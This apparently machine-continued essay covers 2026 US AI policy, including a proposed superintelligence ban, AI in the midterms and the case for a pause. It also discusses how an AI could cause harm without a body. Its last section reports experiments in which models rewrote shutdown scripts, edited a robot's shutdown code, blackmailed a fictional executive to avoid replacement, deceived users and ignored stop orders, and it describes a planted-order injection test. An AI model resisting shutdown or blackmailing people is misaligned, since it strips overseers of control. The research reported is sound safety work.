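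William Lawrence, a climate activist, won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan. Common Dreams reports that he drew support from voters' fears about data centres and then called for a pause on both AI models and data centre construction, citing the danger of bioweapons and rogue AI hackers.

People who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction both want less AI, but they need different laws, so the alliance against AI may break up if some of its members get what they want. A data centre that generated its own power and recycled its water would satisfy many of its neighbours, but it would be just as useful for training a dangerous model. A pause on training new models would not stop children from befriending today's chatbots, or employers from using them to take over office work.

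### Warnings from inside the companies

Some of the people asking for restraint build the systems. In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the speed of development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams also quotes a more careful statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He considered the risk from present models low, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

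Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Evaluators can report a danger, but they can't stop a company from continuing. Coordination would do more to slow development, but it is harder to arrange, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law unless the government approves. Companies also tend to abandon voluntary restraint under competition. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Employees and executives deserve some credit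 for arguing against their own commercial interest, though a company that asks for a slowdown while it is ahead deserves less.

### What the Sanders and Casar bill would do

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026) sets out the bill's main definitions in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports another category, "superintelligence precursor characteristics".

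| What the bill covers | How it identifies such a system | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| Precursors | It can, for example, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions | Ban or restrictions |
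| Advanced AI | Its training took 10²⁵ or more operations | Immediate pause, then federal licensing |

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

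The pause would cover a household robot only if its model had passed the training threshold. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that threshold, so the pause would stop work on successors to models that people have used for years.

The condition for ending the pause is administrative, so a department could meet it by hiring staff and publishing rules even if nobody had discovered how to align a superintelligence. If the department took years to do this, or a hostile president left its posts empty, the pause would become a ban that Congress had never voted for. The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence do address the central concerns, but nobody can say exactly when they have been met.

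Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The objection has some force because the sponsors' announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says that AI models can already create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI, and promises an immediate halt to some such capabilities. How strong the objection is depends largely on how the law would treat precursors. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that have them, while Stan describes one precursor, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign to watch for.

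Casar responds that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has praised medical breakthroughs. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, his and Sanders's summary of their proposal, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current language models come much closer to that description than to exceeding people in most domains.

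Blaze Media's *Bern notice* takes the dangers seriously but doubts that Washington can manage them, pointing to the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025. It concedes that this doesn't prove an AI regulator would fail. Its more serious worry is that politicians would use the department for their own ends, since whoever controlled it could decide which companies' systems went ahead. The bill's advisory board of scientists could expose such decisions but might not be able to prevent them. Casar replies that the alternative leaves companies to set their own limits, which he says no other industry is allowed to do.

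The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of both the ban and the data-centre moratorium will probably have to reintroduce them.

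### AI in the November midterms

The elections on 3 November gave Democrats a majority in the House of Representatives. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report that Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". They also report that Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, appealed to voters' unease about data centres.

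Two groups with money from the AI industry opposed each other, though neither wanted a ban. Leading the Future, partly funded by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, favours light federal rules. Public First wants stricter ones. Half of the $80 million its political arm had raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the main dispute between such groups is whether federal rules should override state AI laws.

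NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and won with 10 of its 17 congressional candidates, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and won with 41 of 48. Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, so its higher success rate is little evidence of its influence. It helped to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June primary. It then lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points.

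It is uncertain how much AI influenced these results. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), written days before the vote, cites polls showing that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that would decide their choice. Both can be true, because someone may call an issue a major factor and still care more about prices. Democrats also did well nationally, so a Democrat who criticised data centres might have won anyway. The results are better evidence that opposing the AI industry is politically safe than that voters want development to stop.

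### Why pause before anyone is certain?

Supporters of a pause argue that developers could resume if the danger proved imaginary, having lost some time, whereas a permanent loss of human control could not be undone. Lawrence argued that even a 5 percent chance of a released bioweapon, an entrenched dictatorship or an economy wrecked by a rogue AI would be too great. That risk alone can't justify a pause, which would also have to reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

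The argument is stronger because there is no tested safety method. Developers do not know how to give a system more capable than themselves the goals they want, or how to confirm that they have succeeded. Sanders said that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. Sceptics such as LeCun reply that engineers will solve these problems as they build. Engineers may do so, but they usually learn from failures, and a pause would give them time to learn from the failures of present systems before stronger ones arrive.

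Some safety researchers worry that a pause would delay their work, because they cannot study the faults of systems that don't exist. But a pause on training would leave existing models available for study, and researchers still have a great deal to learn about those. A pause would be most useful if governments and companies spent the time and money on safety research instead of just waiting to resume.

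Institutions also need time. Legislators take years to write and revise a law, and courts take longer to interpret it, while AI companies release new models every few months. This argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, so people who fear displacement or mass unemployment can accept it too. But its supporters would have to show that governments would use the time. Six months after the 2023 letter, Congress had passed no major AI law, and it had done little more by September 2026.

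### The administration's case for winning

President Trump describes AI development as a race. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", using his preferred term for AI, and that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot" and intends to stay there.

The administration does accept some safeguards. WIBC describes a White House framework from March that would speed up permits for data centres and replace most state rules with one federal standard, while letting states protect children. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump signed an order in June that lets developers voluntarily show new models to the government before release. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with him on internal controls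 and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the accord relies on the companies to police themselves. The administration wants companies to build the most powerful systems first and to check them as they go.

Some people in the industry also object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, as Casar acknowledges. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies didn't, the danger would remain and the United States would have less say over it. This objection is strong against a long pause by one country but weaker against a short one, especially if Trump is right about the size of the American lead, because a country with a large lead can lose a few months and stay ahead.

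Supporters of a pause answer that it could be mutual. Whether a government would keep to such a deal depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose it values winning at 100, a lasting mutual pause at 60, and a catastrophe at −1,000. If the rival has stopped, and r is the probability that going on alone ends in catastrophe, going on is better when

100(1 − r) − 1,000r > 60,

which means when r is below about 3.6 percent. A government that thinks the risk is 1 percent will be tempted to cheat. One that thinks it is 10 percent will prefer to stop as long as the other side does. The numbers are invented, but they show why agreement about the danger could matter as much as trust. A government that expects superintelligence to be a prize will race for it, and one that expects to lose control of it has no reason to want it first.

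The bill would make international agreements official US policy and use export controls to hold back countries that don't join them. Reuters reported that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold talks on AI. Such talks are a necessary step towards a pause.

### Could anyone check?

Rivals that agree to pause AI development need inspections to check that each side complies. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors could count large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, and the most advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

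Finding out what the chips are doing is more difficult. Companies use the same machines to train new models and to answer questions with old ones. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 percent of that speed, would reach the bill's threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

Some companies own hundreds of thousands of such chips and could hide a run of that size among their ordinary work. Inspectors would need records from the chips or regular access to the buildings, and governments may refuse either for security reasons. A higher threshold would be easier to enforce, since a run a hundred times larger would occupy a million chips for a month. But it would also allow more powerful models, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

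A pause can help without perfect verification. If cheaters had to keep their projects small and secret, the most advanced projects would still slow down. How much cheating is tolerable depends on the danger. If the first superintelligence would kill everyone, a single hidden project could be enough to cause that outcome.

### What waiting would cost

A pause would delay whatever good the next systems might do, including new medicines. Suppose, generously, that they would save a million lives a year, so a two-year pause would lose two million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would on average save as many lives as it lost if it cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 4,100, even without counting future generations. Hubinger's estimate of the risk is more than 400 times that reduction.

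This comparison favours a pause, but only if the pause reduces the danger at all. It gives weaker support to a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits for good. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reply that narrower systems could provide most of the medical benefits. That is plausible for designing drugs, though nobody knows which cures would need a more capable system.

Opponents of a pause argue that it could even increase the danger. Companies would keep buying chips while training stopped, so the first model after the pause could be far more powerful than the last one before it. If the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold each year, a developer resuming after two years could jump straight to a run sixteen times as large. That jump would skip the intermediate systems, whose smaller failures might have warned people.

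A government could reduce this risk by raising the limit in steps and requiring tests at each step, which a licensing department could do. It could also restrict the supply of chips or the construction of data centres during the pause. People who fear extinction therefore have their own reason to support neighbours who oppose data centres over electricity bills. Neither measure would stop researchers from finding more efficient ways to train models, so some of the jump would remain.

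## Whether machines would need robot bodies to end human society

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often point out that a program on a server has no hands, so it can't fire a gun or replace a blown fuse. Those who fear it reply that a system able to send messages and money can get people to do such things. Both sides have a point, because an AI system would need different abilities to cause catastrophic harm than to survive it. It might be able to cripple a country through its computers decades before machines could keep a power station running without people.

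### Harm without hands

The simplest way for an AI system to act without a robot body would be to hire people. With an email account and some money, it could hire a courier, a programmer or a laboratory technician without revealing that the employer was an AI. It could also divide a dangerous job into tasks that each looked harmless. But the people it hired could refuse or talk to the police. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence, since AI systems about as capable as people could come to outnumber them and control more resources. That would matter if the systems coordinated against people, but their number alone doesn't imply that they would.

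Machines could attack society more directly through computer networks. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies, and water works, hospitals and electricity grids all rely on software. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns about agents built for armed forces, and security researchers expect some agents to be able to attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without a person directing them. How much damage an attack did and how long recovery took would depend partly on whether there were still staff who could work the equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

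Armed machines would give an AI system bodies that people had already built. Some weapons attack without a person approving each shot. Guns on warships fire at incoming missiles automatically, and Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. RAND, an American research institute, warns in an analysis of robotics and advanced AI that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. It also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if robot owners applied them properly. For a crisis exercise in October 2025, RAND imagined an AI system in control of robots, drones, and water and power supplies, but the exercise is not evidence that this is likely to happen.

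Drones still need people to load, charge and repair them, so a captured fleet would not stay dangerous for long. A government with obedient armed machines is a nearer prospect. Kulveit and colleagues think the risk that people will disobey restrains even dictators, and such a government would not face that risk.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, proposed a study of whether AI could kill every human being. RAND published it in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and Vermeer describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether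 it would try. They did not count a catastrophe as extinction if it left survivors able to rebuild the population.

The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. Nine countries have a combined total of more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that some people would survive even if an AI system launched them all, because humans are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

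Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Leaving fewer than 5,000 would require killing more than 99.9999 percent. The team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly total lethality, but communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to reach each of them. The team could neither establish that disease was a likely route to extinction nor rule it out.

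Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them would leave nowhere habitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis. However, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as admitting that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". Somebody would have to manufacture the gases on that scale without inspectors noticing.

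Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

They thought an attempt would fail if any of these four was missing, but they found it plausible that somebody could build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

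The study is reassuring about extinction but very little else. A nuclear war with a few million survivors would end human society as we know it, but it would not count as extinction under the team's test. The hypothesis also covers only conclusive threats, so a failure to refute it would not have shown that people were safe.

The requirement for a deliberate objective partly reflects the threats the team chose, such as the release of hundreds of megatons of a rare gas, which would not happen by accident. But an automated industry that grew without regard for people could take their farmland and water as a side effect, much as Moravec expected. That would require far more machines than releasing a pathogen.

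One participant in the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI system could kill everyone more easily if it had already taken control. This is surely true, since isolated communities could not hold out for long against whoever ran the food supply and the satellites, but it doesn't explain how people would lose control in the first place. Another participant thinks that existing drones could spread a pathogen, and that RAND was therefore wrong to assume robots need much more development. Drones might manage the initial release, but they couldn't maintain themselves afterwards.

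### What would happen to the computers if everyone died

AI systems run in data centres, which need people to keep them running. If everyone died today, power stations would begin to shut down as fuel ran out or faults went unrepaired. Batteries would keep the servers going for minutes and diesel generators perhaps for a few days. RAND's team likewise concluded that a pandemic would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure AI depends on before the AI system could reach the last survivors.

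Reliable hardware would help only for a while. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept a sealed container of 864 servers running on the seabed off Orkney with nobody inside to repair them, but people had made the servers and supplied the electricity from shore. Replacing the servers takes a chip factory, which needs very pure silicon, specialised gases, and machines with tens of thousands of parts. These depend on mines, refineries, ships and roads, and on the workers who keep them open. The Roko Report, a newsletter, compares an AI system to a comatose patient whom trained staff keep alive.

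Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, calls AI "self-sufficient" when it could maintain itself and keep growing without any human work. In a 2026 interview with the journalist Timothy B. Lee she guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, disagree about how soon that number could fall to zero. She thinks it more likely than not within ten years. He puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty, has a median estimate of fifty years, and allows a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. (In January, Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, had called five to ten years plausible.)

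Until then, an AI system that planned ahead and had a reason to keep running would also have a reason to keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would kill everyone, but their argument requires it to acquire other means of support first. But a system that didn't realise how much it depended on people, or whose goal didn't require it to outlast them, could destroy the society it relied on. So could a person who used AI to make a weapon and didn't care what happened next.

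A machine that depends on people could still rule them, so humans could lose control without any robots. Lee can imagine people wearing cameras and earpieces and carrying out an AI system's instructions at least a decade before robots could do everything people can, though he hopes people would refuse. Butler imagined much the same arrangement in 1863.

### Robot hands

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 percent more than the year before. Most are arms that repeat a programmed movement and rely on people to bring them parts and repair them. Humanoid robots are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, in line with Cotra's rough figure of 10,000 a year.

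Lee and Cotra agree that today's humanoids aren't very useful, but Cotra mainly blames their brains and Lee blames their bodies. Brooks supports Lee, predicting in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He thinks it will take that long because their makers are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla have said they train their robots on video of people doing tasks, and video does not record what the hand feels.

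Brooks describes a demonstration from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed, she can still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles and drops it. The task then takes her about four times as long. A human hand has around 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and nobody has built a robot hand that comes close to matching it.

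The companies can answer that nobody explicitly taught computers to recognise speech or pictures either; the computers learned from large amounts of data. But Brooks points out that engineers had already put that data into a useful form. Speech recognition, for instance, relied on decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. People have no comparable way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back.

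A reader of Brooks's essay reasonably objected that sceptics once said a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to, and language models proved them wrong. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written. No comparable record exists of the movements and sensations of hands, though the companies are trying to create one.

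Some of their results are encouraging. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, reported in April 2025 that its model could control a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not encountered in training, although it still made mistakes. Cotra was impressed by videos in which Google DeepMind's robots coped with small disturbances to their surroundings. Figure said in late 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The tidying shows that a robot can use a skill in an unfamiliar room. The factory result is better evidence of endurance, since the robots performed a narrow task in a place arranged for it. Neither task required anything like a maintenance engineer's skill in finding a loose bolt behind a pump by touch.

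Brooks's case is strongest against the promise that humanoids will take over human jobs without any change to the workplace. It is weaker against the possibility of self-sufficient AI, which could use robots of any shape. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Brooks himself expects robots in many specialised forms within fifteen years. But somebody would first have to rebuild the mines, factories and power lines to suit them.

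Lee worries most about durability. A prototype can't replace a worker if its battery lasts two hours and it goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He learned to expect delays by following Starship, a company that makes wheeled delivery robots. When he visited a university campus to see them, they seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still far from common. He also expects most businesses to prefer a specialised machine that does 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a person doing the rest.

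### Robots that build robots

The number of robots could grow much faster if robots built them. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes this possibility in stages. At first AI systems direct human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar get this figure by assuming that workers become twice as productive, firms run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work. The product is 12, which they round down. Robots then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year with present physical technology and AI doing all the thinking. Later, very small machines might build things molecule by molecule.

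Going from 100,000 robots to one billion would take a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings.

| Time to double | Time from 100,000 robots to one billion |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 6.6 years |
| 1 year | 13.3 years |
| 2 years | 26.6 years |
| 8 years | 106 years |

Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for the shortest doubling time, and the limits that natural resources might impose, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. The longest doubling time roughly matches the pace of industrial robots in 2024, when their number was growing by 9 percent a year, enough to double in about eight years. The industrial figure shows how large a change the forecast requires, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because a new product can grow much faster than an established one.

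Lee expects that once a humanoid has all the necessary abilities, it will take 10 to 20 years to reach between 100 million and a billion affordable ones. If the number starts at 100,000 and reaches a billion, it would have to double every 9 to 18 months, which is close to the rate Davidson and Hadshar propose. He disagrees with them more about when a robot worth mass-producing will exist than about how fast the number of robots could grow.

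The growth in the number of robots depends heavily on how quickly they wear out. Suppose each robot helps build one new robot a year. If none wear out, the number doubles every year. If half the existing robots wear out each year, the number grows by only 50 percent a year and takes nearly 23 years to reach a billion. If they all last one year, the number never grows.

A robot population also has to reproduce everything it uses, including its chips. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* describes an estimate of how fast the whole set of industries could make another copy of itself, based on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The estimate was again a doubling about once a year, assuming free labour. That assumption requires robots that can do the work, so the estimate is not evidence that such robots are near.

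Chip making may be the hardest part to copy. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, it might take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently able system could recover the rest by trial and error. But experiments in a chip factory take time and use up materials, so even a brilliant system could not relearn everything at once.

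The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also treats chip factories as the main difficulty, but suggests that an AI system in secret control of a country might build what it needed in about a year. Its author concedes that the system would be most vulnerable to attack during this time. The one-year figure is speculative, because even a single chip factory takes years to build in the open.

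Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large robots, if a superintelligence directed laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living cells already copy themselves using common materials, but that doesn't show that anyone could design cells to run a computer industry. Lee thinks developing such technology could take decades. Because it remains possible, the number of robots is an incomplete measure of the danger.

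### What would settle the matter

Nobody can safely test whether an AI system without a body could cause a catastrophe, but governments can test parts of such a scenario. For example, they can check whether engineers can restart a power grid by hand after a cyberattack, or whether laboratories would fill a suspicious order from an anonymous customer.

Evidence about self-sufficiency is easier to collect. Cotra wants to see how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids manufacturers produce. Lee would add their price and how easily people can repair them. If specialised robots improve quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that the work still needs people. To test dexterity, Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has proposed fifteen challenges that any eight-year-old could manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter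 off one's own hand. A robot that did them all in an unfamiliar house would be strong evidence against Brooks's view. A chip factory that ran for a year without anybody entering it would be even stronger evidence, especially if its suppliers had done the same.

Cotra would most like somebody to map the whole process that keeps AI running and track over time how many people it needs. An AI system that needed tens of millions of people would have to keep a large part of society working, while one that needed only a few thousand might be able to bribe or coerce them.

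## Whether present systems act against instructions or resist being switched off

As long as AI systems depend on people for electricity and repairs, people can in principle switch them off. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested whether today's systems would comply. News reports tend to describe very different results as "resistance". A system that disables its off switch is much more worrying than one that keeps working after someone tells it to stop, which may only have misunderstood. A system that stops as soon as it is asked may also have broken into a stranger's computer beforehand.

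### A maths quiz with a shutdown script

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In more than 100,000 trials, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave thirteen models a list of easy maths problems, each of which the model called up by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still answered later problems, for example because it had rewritten the script.

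*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) recounts an experiment in which the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the researchers added that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

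Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out during the same quiz. Gemini often described the warning as part of the puzzle. A commenter on the post compared this to an escape room, where a player who is about to take a key and hears that doing so will end the game early might well assume that the announcement belongs to the game. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda spelled out that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model stopped resisting. The models also complied every time when the shutdown came only after the last problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the quiz was poor evidence of a drive to survive, though it did not rule one out.

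Palisade's researchers largely agree. They too think the models were trying to finish the task, and say they never claimed otherwise. They also say the behaviour appeared in about the second thing they tried, which would count against any suspicion that they tried hundreds of set-ups and reported the alarming one.

The remaining dispute is whether it is reassuring that a model "was only trying to finish the task". Russell's coffee robot has no desire to live either, and it disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee. One of the DeepMind researchers replied in the discussion that it matters where the goal comes from. The researcher argued that a model that adopts whatever goal a user types in is a powerful and dangerous tool, but people can add an instruction that shutdown comes first. A model that had its own goal and kept it from one conversation to the next might ignore that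 instruction. Another participant objected that such instructions fix one behaviour at a time, and that nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. This is a good objection, because the quiz shows only that people can correct a fault they have already noticed.

### A robot dog with a red button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a similar test in the physical world. A language model received images from a robot dog's camera, controlled its movements, and had the task of patrolling a room. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the shutdown-related parts of the robot's code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made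 this resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

Ten trials are too few to estimate the rate reliably, since three in ten is compatible with a true rate of roughly 10 to 60 percent. The dog also had a task that conflicted with the button, so this result may have the same explanation as the quiz result.

The test shows that a physical button offers little protection if it works through software that the model can edit. A switch that cut the battery circuit would not depend on such software. If a legged robot needs software to stop safely, its makers would have to prevent the model from editing that software.

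### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that models from every major provider it tested had shown some willingness to do harm, but that it knew of no such case in real use.

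An obvious objection is that the story is contrived, with a threat, a deadline and a secret, and that a model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply continue the plot. Anthropic partly tested this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. One would expect the opposite if the model had only been playing a part. The result raises a different worry that a model may behave better in a test than it would elsewhere.

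Conflicting instructions cannot explain all of this behaviour either. In one variation, quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same aims. Most still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others expressed distrust of the executive or stated that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how far this came from a wish to survive, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. This is the hardest of the laboratory results described here to explain as an attempt to finish a task, although it comes from a single fictional office scenario.

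In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked models to delete another model. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports that models defied the order and deceived users. Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) lists two possible explanations. The models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training text, or their training against causing harm may extend to "harming" a working AI system. Neither explanation requires the model to care about its own survival, but in either case the behaviour would be a problem for companies that use one AI system to supervise another.

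### Sixty-three thousand orders to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest of these tests to use ordinary work. The researchers took records of AI agents doing programming tasks and inserted an order to stop. They tried six versions of the order, including a plain request, a notice of an emergency elsewhere in the company, and a warning that the agent had used 95 percent of its computing allowance. They inserted each version at ten points in each of 150 tasks and gave the results to seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its operator.

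Agents failed to comply with an order to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 percent on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4 percent in sessions recorded from real developers. There were about 1,200 failures in total, and every model failed at least once. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version with no way to check who had sent the order. In a further test, they hid an order to stop inside a file that the agent had to read, where an attacker might put one, and the agent was supposed to keep working.

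| Model (on Terminal-Bench 2) | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted order, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

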